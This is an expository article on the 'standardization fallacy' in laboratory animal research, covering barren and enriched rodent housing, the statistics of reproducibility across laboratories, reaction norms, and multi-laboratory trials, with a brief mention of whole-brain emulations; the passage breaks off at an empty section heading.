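# The standardization fallacy: barren research housing, enriched housing, and emulated minds as research subjects

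## Laboratory housing and why it is kept uniform

Most laboratory mice and rats live in small plastic cages, and laboratories try to keep the cages and animals within an experiment as alike as possible. This practice, called standardization, has long counted as good method in laboratory animal science. Since 2000 Hanno Würbel, an animal welfare researcher now at the University of Bern, has argued that it can defeat its own purpose. He coined the term "standardization fallacy" for trying to make results easier to repeat even if they then hold less widely. He also thinks the bare cages harm the animals and make them poor research subjects. Both arguments grew out of work on rodents, but they may also matter for whole-brain emulations, computer models meant to reproduce a particular brain's function from its measured structure, because an experimenter could hold an emulation's surroundings far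 more constant than those of any caged animal.

### A conventional cage and an enriched one

Researchers use mice more than any other animal, and usually keep them in transparent plastic boxes with dry food, water and bedding such as sawdust. *Effects of housing conditions on stress, depressive like behavior and sensory-motor performances* compares cages with floor areas of about 500 and 800 square centimetres; a sheet of A4 paper covers about 620. At Stanford University, according to *The epidemiology of fighting in group-housed laboratory mice*, one to five adults, generally of the same sex, share such a cage. The lights are on for twelve hours and off for twelve, the room is between 20 and 26 °C, and the humidity is between 30 and 70 per cent. Five mice is also the customary limit for a typical plastic cage in the United States, where the official space recommendations have hardly changed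 since 1972, according to *The Effect of Cage Space on Behavior and Reproduction*. Housing with little more than bedding, food and water is called barren or conventional housing.

Enriched housing adds space, shelter, nesting material, objects or company that let the animal behave as its species does. How much it adds varies widely. *Effects of Cage Enrichment on Behavior, Welfare and Outcome Variability in Female Mice* (Bailoo, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) compared four kinds of housing, using 192 mice kept three to a cage. The barren cage had only bedding. The next had bedding and nesting material, either ten grams of a commercial product or three paper tissues. An enriched cage had deeper bedding, nesting material, a tunnel, a shelter and more height.

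The most elaborate home joined an ordinary laboratory cage to a large pet-shop cage through a clear tube six centimetres wide. The pet-shop cage had a raised platform with a wooden ladder and a wooden shelter on top. A plastic hammock hung from the lid, near a second supply of food and water, and a bridge of rope and wood connected two hanging coconuts. The mice also had paper shelters and tunnels, and the experimenters swapped in different items every week.

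These furnishings match how mice behave when they have the choice. Mice prefer to rest at 30 to 32 °C, well above the temperature of a normal animal room, and a good nest makes up some of the difference. According to *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice*, rodents spend almost a fifth of their time on nesting material. They also need something to gnaw, because their incisors never stop growing, and they will burrow and forage if they have a substrate and scattered food. A single box also limits how mice can divide their space. In *Standard laboratory housing for mice restricts their ability to segregate space*, mice with three cages joined by tunnels put the nest in one and the latrine in another.

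The line between standard and enriched housing has shifted over time and differs from place to place. Many laboratories now routinely give mice nesting material. In the six-laboratory trial described in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, even the mice in the standardized condition had two soft tissues in the cage, while others had a plastic house, or a climbing structure and a ladder. *What Can Laboratory Animal Facility Managers Do to Improve the Welfare* notes that European law is clear about minimum cage dimensions but much less clear about what goes inside. "Standard housing" in one paper may therefore be "enriched housing" in another, so readers have to check what the cages contained.

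### What shaped the conventional cage

Bailoo and colleagues name four pressures behind the conventional cage: economics, ergonomics, hygiene and standardization. Small cages let a facility hold more animals per room with less equipment and labour. The added expense of larger cages is clearest with rats. *Applying the 3Rs*, a British case study of rat cage height, cites a legal minimum of only 14 centimetres. Tall cages with several levels already exist, such as those at the Research Institutes of Sweden, but a facility needs the right equipment to move and clean them.

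Handling and hygiene also favor bare cages. A technician can see every mouse through the wall of a clear, empty box but has to search for them in a cage with deep bedding and a shelter. Smooth plastic is easier to sanitize than a rope bridge. Empty boxes are also easier to keep uniform, because furnished cages start alike and then diverge as the mice shred, bury and rearrange what is in them. The review *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* concludes that rodent housing has largely followed standardization and human convenience.

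Laboratories would have reasons of cost, handling and hygiene to use bare cages even if uniformity had no scientific value. The scientific case for uniformity therefore needs to be judged separately.

### The case for uniform conditions

*The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (Russell and Burch, 1959) traces an animal's response to a drug or test back to its causes. Genes and early environment give the adult animal lasting traits, and those traits and the conditions during testing produce the response. Anyone who wants different animals to respond alike must therefore control their breeding, rearing and test conditions.

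Small changes in an animal's surroundings can affect an experiment. Russell and Burch report a mouse colony in which growth slowed at weekends, apparently because the mice were more active when no people were in the building. The pharmacologist Michael Chance, whose work they describe, thought that knocking off a water bottle and putting it back disturbed a rat's physiology enough to affect a drug test. If such small disturbances can change results, it seems sensible to control housing strictly.

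From here the textbook argument takes two steps. It begins with variation within an experiment, the differences among the animals of one study. Suppose an experimenter compares a treated group with an untreated one and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A standard approximation for the number of animals needed in each group is

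n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation among animals treated alike and d is the difference the experimenter hopes to detect. If the treatment changes the time a mouse spends in one part of a maze by 5 seconds, and mice ordinarily differ with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, each group needs about 64 mice. Halve the standard deviation and 16 will do. The saving grows with the square of the reduction, which is why experimenters care so much about it.

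When Bailoo and colleagues planned their own study, the existing literature suggested 12 mice per group. They doubled this to 24 because they expected some measures to vary more than 12 mice allowed for, including behaviour on the elevated plus-maze, a raised cross-shaped walkway used to gauge anxiety. They also wanted a margin for animals lost during the study.

Treating the groups uniformly also protects a study's internal validity, the rigour with which it isolates the treatment as the cause of any difference between them. Witjes, Boleij and Halffman (2020), in *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, describe a common way to lose it. A laboratory breeds its own mutant mice but buys the normal mice for comparison from a commercial supplier. The two groups have grown up with different gut microbes, which may cause a difference that the experimenter credits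 to the mutation.

The argument's other step concerns variation between experiments. Results are reproducible in this sense if independent replicate studies give similar results. If genes, rearing and test conditions determine the response, laboratories that match all of these should get similar results. Using the same protocol in different laboratories is called harmonization. Drug and chemical companies have a further motive, since regulators need to compare one safety study with another. Toxicology guidelines therefore specify housing too. For example, an international test guideline cited in *Assessment of Behavioral, Clinical, and Histological Outcomes in Sprague-Dawley Rats* allows no more than five rats to a cage.

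Agreement between experiments is harder to get than this reasoning suggests. Witjes and colleagues describe a series of experiments by the physiologist McCabe and her team on a drug's effect on bone density in mice. The team used the same facility and similar mice from the same vendor, but one experiment showed a loss of bone density, another a gain, and another no effect. Their best guess was that gut microbes, which nobody had standardized, differed between the batches of mice and altered the response to the drug. This could be a reason to standardize the microbes as well, but it also shows how long the list of things to control may become.

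External validity is how far a result holds in other conditions, populations or species, and even a flawless study can lack it. Witjes and colleagues cite work on genetically similar mice from four vendors, which differed in their susceptibility to *Salmonella* because some carried gut bacteria that competed with it for resources. An experimenter could study the infection correctly in one vendor's mice, replicate the result, and still be wrong about another vendor's mice.

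Many such failures involve an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of an effect depends on something else, such as genotype, housing or laboratory. In an invented example, untreated mice spend 20 seconds in the open part of a maze and drugged mice spend 30. If a nest adds 5 seconds to both groups, the drug's effect is still 10 seconds. If the nest adds 5 seconds to the untreated mice only, the effect falls to 5 seconds. By the 1940s, Chance had found that amphetamine and other drugs were up to ten times more toxic to mice in crowded cages. A single toxicity figure for these drugs would therefore be misleading without a description of the cage.

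Russell and Burch saw another gap in the textbook case. They wrote that almost everyone had assumed any constant environment would do, provided it was not grossly unhealthy. Chance tested this assumption on young female rats by measuring how much their ovaries grew in response to a hormone. Housing affected the average response and its spread in different ways. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean) for rats housed in pairs was less than a quarter of that for rats housed alone. By the formula above, an experimenter looking for the same percentage difference would need about a sixteenth as many animals if they were housed in pairs. Russell and Burch concluded that some conditions must be "not only constant but right".

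Conventional cages are both uniform and barren, but a laboratory can furnish every cage identically, so the need for uniformity does not justify barren housing. Better conditions do not necessarily give steadier data, however. Russell and Burch had suggestive evidence from peas, which varied least at the temperatures where they grew best, but Chance himself warned that nobody had yet shown such a link in laboratory animals and cautioned against assuming one.

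### Reduction against refinement

Russell and Burch's book is best known for the 3Rs, now the common framework for the ethics of animal experiments. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* quotes their definitions. Replacement means using insentient material in place of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount and precision of information. Refinement means making inhumane procedures less frequent or less severe for the animals that experimenters still use.

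The moral case for standardization came from reduction, the aim of using fewer animals. Russell and Burch called reduction the most "obviously, immediately, and universally advantageous" of the three Rs, and held that removing an unwanted source of variance brings greater precision "and hence fewer experimental animals". An experiment too small to answer its question does not save animals. Festing and Altman, in *Guidelines for the Design and Statistical Analysis of Experiments Using Laboratory Animals*, likewise ask for the smallest number that meets the scientific aim, but not so few that the experimenter misses an important effect or has to repeat the work. On this view, keeping cages identical spares animals by reducing variance.

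Enrichment can equally well be classed as refinement, which is how *3R-Refinement principles* and much of the recent literature classify it. Refinement then conflicts with reduction if furnished cages make mice more variable, because each mouse lives better but the experimenter needs more mice. If the cages don't increase variation, there is no conflict.

Some scientists also worry about how enrichment affects the animals' bodies. Greenough and Benefiel, in *Enriching the Housing of the Laboratory Rodent*, note that rats from complex cages have 20 to 25 per cent more synapses per neuron in the visual cortex than rats kept alone in barren ones. Laboratories usually buy rats as young adults, so if the rats were suddenly moved to an enriched cage, their brains would be changing just as the experiment began. Timo Nevalainen, in a paper that appears with theirs, notes that softwood bedding can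 give off compounds called pinenes, which cause major changes in liver enzymes, and that some enrichment items contain them too. He thought a new item in the cage could interfere with a study by changing the variance or the mean of the results, though the mean should change equally in all groups. It will do so only if the item does not interact with the treatment.

Researchers disagree about whether enriched or barren housing needs to be justified. Greenough and Benefiel want researchers to show that enrichment doesn't affect a study's results, or to measure its effects and allow for them, before imposing it on the animals. They also doubt that enrichment is always better for the animals. Würbel and others regard the barren cage as an untested treatment too. They associate it with stereotypies (repeated, unvarying behaviours with no apparent function, such as bar-gnawing) and argue that uniform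 housing hides its effects because every animal in the study shares them. In *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, Török and Bárdos (2026) similarly describe mouse housing as highly standardized but impoverished, and warn that it may bias results consistently in one direction, which using more mice would not correct.

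## Würbel's two arguments against barren, uniform housing

Würbel objected to uniform housing in 2000 because it limits what experimenters can learn from their animals, and to barren housing in 2001 because of how small, empty cages affect mice. The two objections need different evidence, and a laboratory could solve either problem without solving the other.

### The letter of 2000

In the late 1990s geneticists were breeding mice with a single gene disabled, known as knockouts, and putting them through mazes and other tests to learn what the gene did. This work is called behavioural phenotyping, a phenotype being the traits an animal shows. In 1999 three laboratories reported that they had tested the same strains under closely matched conditions and still got partly different results. In a one-page letter to *Nature Genetics*, *Behaviour and the standardization fallacy* (2000), Würbel argued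 against the natural response of matching laboratories even more closely.

Würbel asked what would happen if standardization succeeded completely. Every mouse in the experiment would have the same genes, upbringing and cage, and every mouse in a group would respond in the same way. Twenty such mice would provide no more information than one, so the experiment would be a single-case study with, in his words, "zero information gain". Its result would be exact, but it would describe one combination of genes and surroundings, and the data would not show whether it held for any other.

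If a second laboratory copies those conditions perfectly and gets the same result, it has only run the same case again. Agreement between two experiments is good evidence for a general effect when the effect appears despite many small differences between them. Removing those differences makes laboratories agree more often, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the effect is general.

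Würbel also held that external validity is a property of a result and that standardization does not create it. The effect of disabling a gene either extends to other strains and cages or it doesn't. An experimenter can find out which, but controlling the room more tightly only narrows the range of conditions tested.

Würbel's remedy was to vary the conditions systematically. Suppose an experimenter keeps half of the knockout mice and half of the normal mice in bare cages and the rest in furnished ones, then finds that the knockouts avoid the open part of a maze more. If the difference appears in both kinds of cage, it holds across at least those two conditions. If it appears only in the bare cages, there is an interaction between gene and housing, which a study in bare cages alone would have reported simply as the effect of the gene. Würbel's 2002 conference paper *Housing matters* described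 some knockouts that behaved differently from normal mice after a standard upbringing, but not if they had lived in richer surroundings or if people had handled them as pups.

Würbel had already published a longer version of the argument in January of that year, in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced* (Würbel, 2002). He wrote that any animal experiment is a compromise between abstraction, which makes a project practicable, and complexity, which keeps it close to what it is meant to model. Textbooks of laboratory animal science generally favour abstraction. He thought this was especially harmful in studies of traits such as learning, memory and anxiety, because the environment affects them so strongly. In *Environmental standardization*, Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009) wrote that highly standardized experiments may produce local "truths" with little external validity.

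### How a more precise experiment can mislead

Real laboratories never reach perfect standardization, so the practical question is what happens as they get closer to it. Some simple statistics give an answer. Suppose many laboratories could run the same experiment, and the true effect of the treatment differs somewhat from one to the next because their conditions differ. Call the average of these true effects μ and their standard deviation τ. Within any one laboratory, animals treated alike differ with standard deviation s, and each group contains n animals. The estimate from a single laboratory then varies around μ with variance

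τ² + 2s²/n

The term 2s²/n reflects differences among the animals, and it shrinks if the experimenter uses more animals or makes them more alike. The term τ² reflects conditions particular to the laboratory, which all its animals share, so adding animals does not reduce it. A laboratory working alone cannot estimate τ², so its confidence interval, the range of values it reports as compatible with its data, is based only on 2s²/n.

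In a hypothetical experiment with 12 animals per group, the average effect is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across laboratories. Stricter standardization halves the standard deviation among the animals, from 1 to 0.5, but doesn't change the differences between laboratories.

| | Animals' standard deviation 1 | Animals' standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval around the estimate | ±0.80 | ±0.40 |
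| Chance that it contains this laboratory's own true effect | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that it contains the average effect across laboratories | 63% | 37% |
| Chance that a second laboratory's estimate falls inside it | 47% | 27% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate around the average effect | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The more uniform experiment is twice as precise about the effect in its own laboratory, but much more likely to mislead about the treatment in general. Its estimate is a little closer to the average effect (0.83 against 0.90), but its interval has shrunk far more than its error. Replication also appears to get worse. If the laboratories did not differ, a second estimate would fall inside the first laboratory's interval about 83 per cent of the time. Here the figure drops from 47 to 27 per cent, although neither laboratory has made a mistake.

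The example assumes that standardization does not change τ, but harmonization aims to reduce τ as well. If it halved τ to 0.4 while the animals' standard deviation also halved, the interval's chance of containing the average effect would return to 63 per cent. Only trials in several laboratories can show how far a common protocol brings their results together. Even if it works, the matched laboratories share an average that holds under their protocol, and a laboratory outside the scheme may get a different one. For this reason *External validity in translational biomedicine* treats the idea of one true population mean as a fiction. The μ in the example is an average over whichever laboratories one has in mind.

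Spreading the animals across several laboratories helps more. If four laboratories each tested three animals per group, the total would still be 24 mice. With a standard deviation among animals of 1, their combined estimate would vary around the average effect with a standard deviation of about 0.57, compared with 0.83 for the strictly standardized single laboratory.

A laboratory that has to work alone can at least widen its interval. Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, describe a method of this kind from Kafkafi and colleagues, the random lab model, which adds a term for the expected differences between laboratories to the standard error:

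SE = √( s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) + 2s²<sub>G×E</sub> )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and s²<sub>G×E</sub> is the variance from interactions between genotype and environment. In the example the added term equals τ², or 0.64. The intervals that include this term are about ±1.76 for the variable animals and ±1.62 for the uniform ones, so halving the animals' standard deviation narrows the interval very little. Around an estimate of 1, both intervals include zero, and a laboratory that used them would often have to report an inconclusive result. The added term also cannot be estimated from a single experiment. Voelkl and Würbel hope that large databases and meta-analyses will eventually provide rough values for particular kinds of research.

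### Reaction norms

The example assumes that the true effect differs between laboratories. Würbel's biological reason for expecting this is the reaction norm, the range of traits that one genotype produces across environments. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909. Voelkl and Würbel treat it as a function h, where h(x) is the average value of a genotype's trait when some feature of the environment, such as temperature, has the value x. Each genotype has its own function, which can be plotted as a line on a graph.

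Whether an experiment's result holds in other environments depends on the shape of the lines. If the lines for normal and mutant mice are flat, the environment affects neither. If they slope but stay parallel, both kinds of mouse change with the environment but the gap between them does not, so a study of the mutation gives the same answer everywhere. If the lines are not parallel, the gap changes with the environment, so the answer can depend on where the study is done.

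Suppose normal mice spend 20 seconds in the open part of a maze whatever the temperature of their room, while mutants spend 20 seconds there if housed at 20 °C, 15 seconds at 23 °C and 10 seconds at 26 °C. All three temperatures are acceptable in an animal house. A laboratory that keeps its room at exactly 20 °C will report that the mutation has no effect, and one that keeps its room at exactly 26 °C will report that it halves the time. Each laboratory can replicate its own result. Anyone comparing the two reports will suspect that one laboratory made an error, but both results are correct for the temperatures at which the mice were housed.

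An inbred strain in a standardized laboratory occupies a very short stretch of one reaction norm, so Voelkl and Würbel conclude that a study that fails to reproduce a result may have tested another stretch. They cite two industry reports, in which researchers at Bayer fully reproduced only 14 of 67 published findings and researchers at Amgen only 6 of 53. These figures do not show that reaction norms were to blame, because small samples, selective publication, flexible analysis and occasionally fraud could produce the same pattern, as Voelkl and Würbel acknowledge.

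Voelkl and Würbel accept that careful experimenters control the factors that matter most, such as temperature, or build them into the analysis. They call these dominating factors. Many minor influences remain, such as noise, smells, gut microbes and the person who handles the mice. Each may have little effect, but together they can have a substantial one. As experimenters remove other sources of variation, these influences account for a growing share of what is left. In the worked example, the differences between laboratories make up 79 per cent of the variance of an estimate when the animals' standard deviation is 1, and 94 per cent when it is 0.5.

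### The restatement of 2020

In March 2019, specialists in animal biology, experimental design and statistics met at Blonay in Switzerland to discuss the problem. *Reproducibility of animal research in light of biological variation* (Voelkl et al., 2020), the article that followed, has eleven authors, including Würbel. It makes the letter's argument broader and more practical.

They think the usual view of standardization contains two mistakes. The first is treating biological variation as measurement noise. In physics, holding everything constant reduces measurement error and also makes results more widely valid, and they suspect this success has encouraged biologists to expect the same. The second is assuming that a pure treatment effect will emerge once the experimenter has removed enough interference. If the response always depends on the animal's genes and history, a treatment only has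 effects within some range of animals and conditions, which they call the inference space of the study.

They add that laboratories cannot all standardize to the same conditions, because staff, buildings and microbes differ, so each one standardizes to its own local conditions. Stricter control may then make animals more alike within each laboratory but more different between laboratories. A change that looks minor can also affect one kind of mouse and not another. For example, moving mice from open cages to individually ventilated ones altered the behaviour of a mutant strain used as a model of schizophrenia, but not that of three common inbred strains.

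Genetic uniformity may not even increase precision as much as experimenters expect. Voelkl and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 241 data sets that found no overall difference in variability between inbred mice and outbred mice, whose genes differ from animal to animal. One possible explanation is that inbreeding removes some of the genetic buffering that keeps development steady, so inbred animals react more to small disturbances.

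Voelkl and colleagues recommend making heterogenization the default for nearly all animal experiments, preferably through the randomized block design, an old method from agricultural statistics. The experimenter divides the animals into small blocks, makes the animals within each block as alike as possible, and randomly assigns some of them to the treatment. The blocks differ from one another, for example in the animals' age, their housing or the week of testing. Because the experimenter compares treated and untreated animals within each block, differences between blocks do not obscure the treatment effect, and an effect that appears in most blocks has held under somewhat varied conditions. Voelkl and colleagues say this usually takes no more animals than a fully standardized study of the same power, though it takes more if the experimenter also wants to measure how housing or age changes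 the effect.

They don't want experimenters to vary everything, because that would make experiments unmanageable. They allow strict uniformity where earlier work has shown an outcome to be robust, or where the question is limited to one context, such as a disease that affects only one sex. They also concede that the direct evidence for the fallacy was still limited to simulations and a few dedicated experiments. The statistical argument is sound if treatment effects vary between laboratories as much as they suppose. Experiments are needed to determine how much the effects do vary, and whether blocks built around age or housing capture enough of that variation to help.

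### The abnormal-animal argument

Würbel's other argument, unlike the first, depends on whether the cage is a good place for a mouse. Rodents grow up in small cages that lack key features of their natural habitats, and he thinks this alters their brains. *Ideal homes?* (Würbel, 2001) describes three ways this might happen.

One argument is that early deprivation can alter the brain, which develops partly in response to what a young animal sees, hears, smells and does. In *Housing matters*, Würbel adds that the wrong input during development can also disrupt normal function.

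Another is the thwarting of what he calls behavioural response rules. Much of a rodent's behaviour follows rules that link a situation to an action, and in a suitable habitat the action changes the situation. An animal might, for example, dig until it is inside a burrow. In a plastic box with two centimetres of sawdust, however long it digs, it never reaches the condition that would end the digging. On this account, a stereotypy such as bar-gnawing can develop from ordinary behaviour that the cage prevents the animal from completing.

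The remaining route is adaptation to a particular habitat. Animals adjust as they grow, and those adjustments are useful if the conditions that prompt them resemble those of adult life. A cage can disrupt this process and leave the adult with a maladapted brain.

Würbel's boldest claim was about stereotypies, which many scientists regarded as harmless habits of animals with nothing else to do. In 2002 he wrote that recent evidence pointed to a cage-induced malfunction of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select and stop actions. If that is right, a neuroscientist who studies movement, habit or drug effects in mice with stereotypies is working with animals in which the relevant part of the brain already malfunctions. The strength of this evidence, then and now, depends on studies that compare animals from barren and enriched cages.

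An abnormal basal ganglia circuit matters a great deal to a study of compulsive behaviour and perhaps very little to a study of a skin ointment. Würbel expected such problems "especially in behavioural neuroscience". The abnormality is always a problem for an experimenter who wants to describe a normal mouse, but for one who just wants to compare treated with untreated mice, it is a problem only if it changes the effect of the treatment.

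Reaction norms connect the abnormal-animal argument to the standardization fallacy. Voelkl and Würbel point out that a species' reaction norm evolved over a certain range of environments, and that conditions far outside this range can overtax the animal and produce pathological responses. The standardization fallacy concerns studying a single point on the reaction norm, wherever it lies, while the abnormal-animal argument is that the conventional cage falls outside the range in which the reaction norm still describes a healthy animal.

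Either argument can therefore be right without the other. A laboratory could give every mouse the same deep bedding, nest, shelter and tunnel. Its animals would live better, and Würbel (2007) argues in *Environmental Enrichment does not Disrupt Standardisation of Animal Experiments* that enrichment and uniformity are compatible. But the experiment would still cover one strain in one set of conditions, and its results might not replicate in another laboratory. A different laboratory could keep its mice in bare cages and vary their age, strain, temperature and time of testing. Its results would probably replicate better in other laboratories that use bare cages, but all of its mice would still be deprived. If the deprivation altered a drug's effect in every mouse, varying their age or strain would not reveal it.

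In 2002, Würbel called for conditions that meet the needs of the species and for systematic variation of those conditions. The first change limits the second. An obvious way to vary housing is to keep some mice in barren cages and others in enriched ones, as in the maze example above, but anyone who accepts the abnormal-animal argument will not want to house animals badly for the sake of variety. Researchers then have to vary housing among adequate cages, which leaves out the comparison most likely to reveal that older results depended on the barren cage.

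### The defence of standardization

Würbel's longer paper of 2002 appeared in the first issue of the journal *Genes, Brain and Behavior*, directly followed by a reply from Franz Josef van der Staay and Thomas Steckler. They titled it *The fallacy of behavioral phenotyping without standardisation*, reversing his phrase "the standardization fallacy". The year before, in *Behavioural phenotyping of mouse mutants*, Van der Staay and Steckler (2001) had argued that standardization of breeding, housing and testing is "essential" because researchers building a mouse model of a disease have to go back and forth between data and theory, comparing results within and between laboratories as they go.

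Comparing results between laboratories does require keeping some conditions the same. If two laboratories use different mazes, cages and strains and get different results, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Databases of how common mouse strains normally behave also depend on laboratories measuring them in similar ways. Work on gut microbes has revived the argument. Witjes and colleagues describe MacPherson and McCoy's proposal to standardize the microbes that laboratory mice carry, for the same reasons that laboratories standardize cages.

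Defenders of standardization later turned this into a sequence of experiments. An experimenter first repeats a new finding as exactly as possible, under strict control, to check that it was not a fluke. Further replications deliberately change a few procedures, vary the rearing, housing, sex or age of the animals, or ask the same question with a different test. The defenders accepted that a highly standardized first study might give a result peculiar to its own conditions, but argued that someone would discover this as soon as they tried to repeat the study or change its conditions. They regarded that risk as smaller than the benefits of control.

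The worked example gives this plan some support, because a first study that aims only to detect an effect does better with uniform mice. A laboratory has about a 77 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the average effect if it uses the more uniform animals, compared with about 59 per cent if it uses the more variable ones. But the more uniform animals also raise the chance of a significant effect in the opposite direction, from about 2 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. That result could still be true of the laboratory that found it.

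The plan to standardize first depends on the later stage taking place, but Voelkl and Würbel observe that funders and journal editors generally do not demand independent replication, so a local result can enter the literature and stay there untested. The plan also misses effects at the start. In the temperature example, the laboratory at 20 °C would find no effect of the mutation, drop it, and never test it in a warmer room. Voelkl and colleagues therefore want variation in exploratory studies too. They count the animals used across a whole research programme, including those in failed follow-ups, whereas the textbook argument counts only those in one experiment.

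The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A block design uses strict control within each block, and van der Staay and Steckler's side expected researchers to vary housing and strain eventually. The two sides differ over when variation should start and what a scientist may claim before then. Statistics can also help where many laboratories use similar methods, since the analysis can include a term for how the treatment's effect changes from one laboratory to another. According to BMJ's *Why standardisation threatens reproducibility* (2018), scientists still have a duty to report the scope and limits of their results, and this should be part of the ethical review that weighs the harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

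### When a local result still carries information

Taken literally, "zero information gain" is too strong. A perfectly standardized experiment would still show that the treatment can have the effect in at least one kind of animal under one set of conditions, which would refute the claim that the gene never influences memory. Würbel's phrase applies to learning how the treatment works across a population, and even there it describes a limiting case, because inbred mice in identical cages still differ from each other, sometimes by a surprising amount.

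How well one laboratory's result predicts results elsewhere depends on how large the average effect is relative to its spread across laboratories. In the worked example the average effect is 1 and the spread is 0.8. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 89 per cent of laboratories would have a positive effect. A single standardized study is then a fairly good guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size, as its 37 per cent coverage shows. With a spread of 2, only about 69 per cent of laboratories would have a positive effect, so the direction would be doubtful too.

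*Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies* (2022), a study from Zurich and Helsinki, suggests that some well-known differences between mouse strains are dependable. A 25-year-old woman and a 49-year-old man each tested mice of two common inbred strains in both cities, 96 mice in all. The researchers made no special effort to match the laboratories. The cages had a floor area of 820 square centimetres in Zurich and 501 in Helsinki, and the mice were tested during their dark phase in Zurich and their light phase in Helsinki.

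The experimenter and the city both changed the size of the differences between strains, but they did not reverse the overall conclusions. DBA/2J mice were more anxious than C57BL/6J mice in both cities and with both experimenters. The researchers got this consistent result by combining many measures of the same trait, and they warn that single measures are less reliable. They had also picked two strains known to behave very differently. The subtle effect of a single gene or a modest dose of a drug could disappear or change sign much more easily, and the study does not show that such effects would hold in both Zurich and Helsinki.

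A local result is more useful if the experimenter knows what it depends on. *External validity in translational biomedicine* describes external validity as an understanding of the conditions that enable a cause to have its effect. The *Salmonella* experiments on mice from four vendors are an example. Once experimenters know which gut bacteria protect the mice, they can test a fifth vendor's mice for those bacteria and predict the result before infecting them.

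## Experiments repeated in several laboratories

Würbel's statistical argument depends on how much a treatment's effect varies between laboratories, and on whether laboratories can remove that variation by copying each other's conditions. Researchers can investigate both by running the same experiment in several laboratories.

Only variation in the treatment's effect, which τ measured in the worked example, matters here. If all the mice run further in one building than in another by the same amount, the difference between treated and untreated animals stays the same.

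### Three laboratories in 1999

The best-known trial prompted Würbel's letter. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested the same eight kinds of mice in three laboratories at the same time. These included several inbred strains and one mutant with a disabled gene. The six behavioural tests covered movement, anxiety and drinking, among other things. The laboratories used the same apparatus and test protocols, and they matched many features of the animals' surroundings.

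The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours. But the laboratories also differed systematically from each other, and in some tests the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory. Some tests gave contradictory findings in different laboratories. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek concluded that experiments on mutants "may yield results that are idiosyncratic to a particular laboratory". A laboratory that breeds a mutant usually compares it with normal mice in its own building, so it cannot notice such a discrepancy.

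Differences remained despite matching. The trial had no comparison group of laboratories that each worked in their own way, so it does not show how large the differences would have been without matching. Three laboratories are also too few to reliably estimate how much effects vary among laboratories in general.

### Resampling 440 published experiments

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, used published data to estimate how often a single laboratory gets the size of an effect right. Würbel was one of the four authors. They started with 50 experiments on whether cooling limits brain damage in rodents after a stroke. On average, cooling reduced the volume of dead tissue by 47.8 per cent (95 per cent interval 40.6 to 55.0), which they took as the true effect.

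Voelkl and colleagues then simulated new experiments on a computer. For an experiment in a single laboratory, the program picked one of the 50 studies at random and drew 12 values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation reported for that study's untreated animals. It drew 12 more from the distribution for the treated animals, then calculated the difference between the groups and a 95 per cent interval around it. For an experiment in several laboratories, it picked two, three or four studies and divided the same total of 24 animals among them. The researchers ran 100,000 simulated single-laboratory experiments and compared the results with those of the multi-laboratory designs.

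| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | Intervals that contained the average effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time. Of the simulated single-laboratory experiments, 82 per cent detected an effect of cooling, but fewer than half produced an interval that contained the true effect. In a sample of 15 of these experiments, the estimates ranged from cooling making the damage worse to cooling preventing it almost entirely.

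Adding a second laboratory brought the biggest improvement, without extra animals. Voelkl and colleagues note that American and European drug regulators had similarly recommended replicating a study at least once.

Larger samples in a single laboratory did worse on the same measure, as expected from the worked example. With 6, 12 and 24 mice per group and a standard deviation among animals of 1, the interval contains the average effect about 75, 63 and 49 per cent of the time. The percentage falls because the interval shrinks much faster than the estimate improves. The estimate's standard deviation around the average effect falls only from 0.99 to 0.90 and then 0.85. Voelkl and colleagues write that larger samples make results "less accurate", which is true of the intervals but not of the estimates.

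Even with four laboratories, coverage fell short of 95 per cent. The analysis allowed for differences in each laboratory's general level but not for differences in the treatment's effect between laboratories, so it counted those as ordinary variation among animals. In the worked example, the same kind of analysis with four laboratories and three mice per group in each would give a confidence interval that contains the average effect a little under 90 per cent of the time.

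Splitting a small number of animals among several laboratories also makes an experiment more likely to miss an effect. With 12 animals in total, the proportion of experiments that missed the effect rose from 30 per cent with one laboratory to 36 per cent with three, because the intervals widened. Voelkl and colleagues recommend the multi-laboratory design only if a single-laboratory study of the same size would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

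They repeated the exercise for 12 other treatments of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, ranging from a clot-dissolving drug to stem cells, which brought the total to 440 studies. Coverage rose with the number of laboratories for every treatment. The median I² for the 13 treatments was 85 per cent, and the range was 42 to 97. I² is the share of the variation among results that is not due to chance differences between samples of animals, so most of the disagreement between these studies was not due to chance.

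The simulation takes the average of published studies as the true effect of cooling, 47.8 per cent. Publication bias and poor methods tend to inflate such averages, so the true effect may be smaller. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that nothing suggests correcting the bias would make the studies agree with one another.

A bigger problem is that the 50 laboratories never tried to match their experiments. They used different strains, procedures and ways of measuring the damage, and sometimes different species. Voelkl and colleagues accept that laboratories following a common plan with one strain would probably differ less. The 48 per cent figure describes well what a reader faces when relying on a single paper from this literature, but it does not show that a common protocol would fail.

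### Seven laboratories with and without a common protocol

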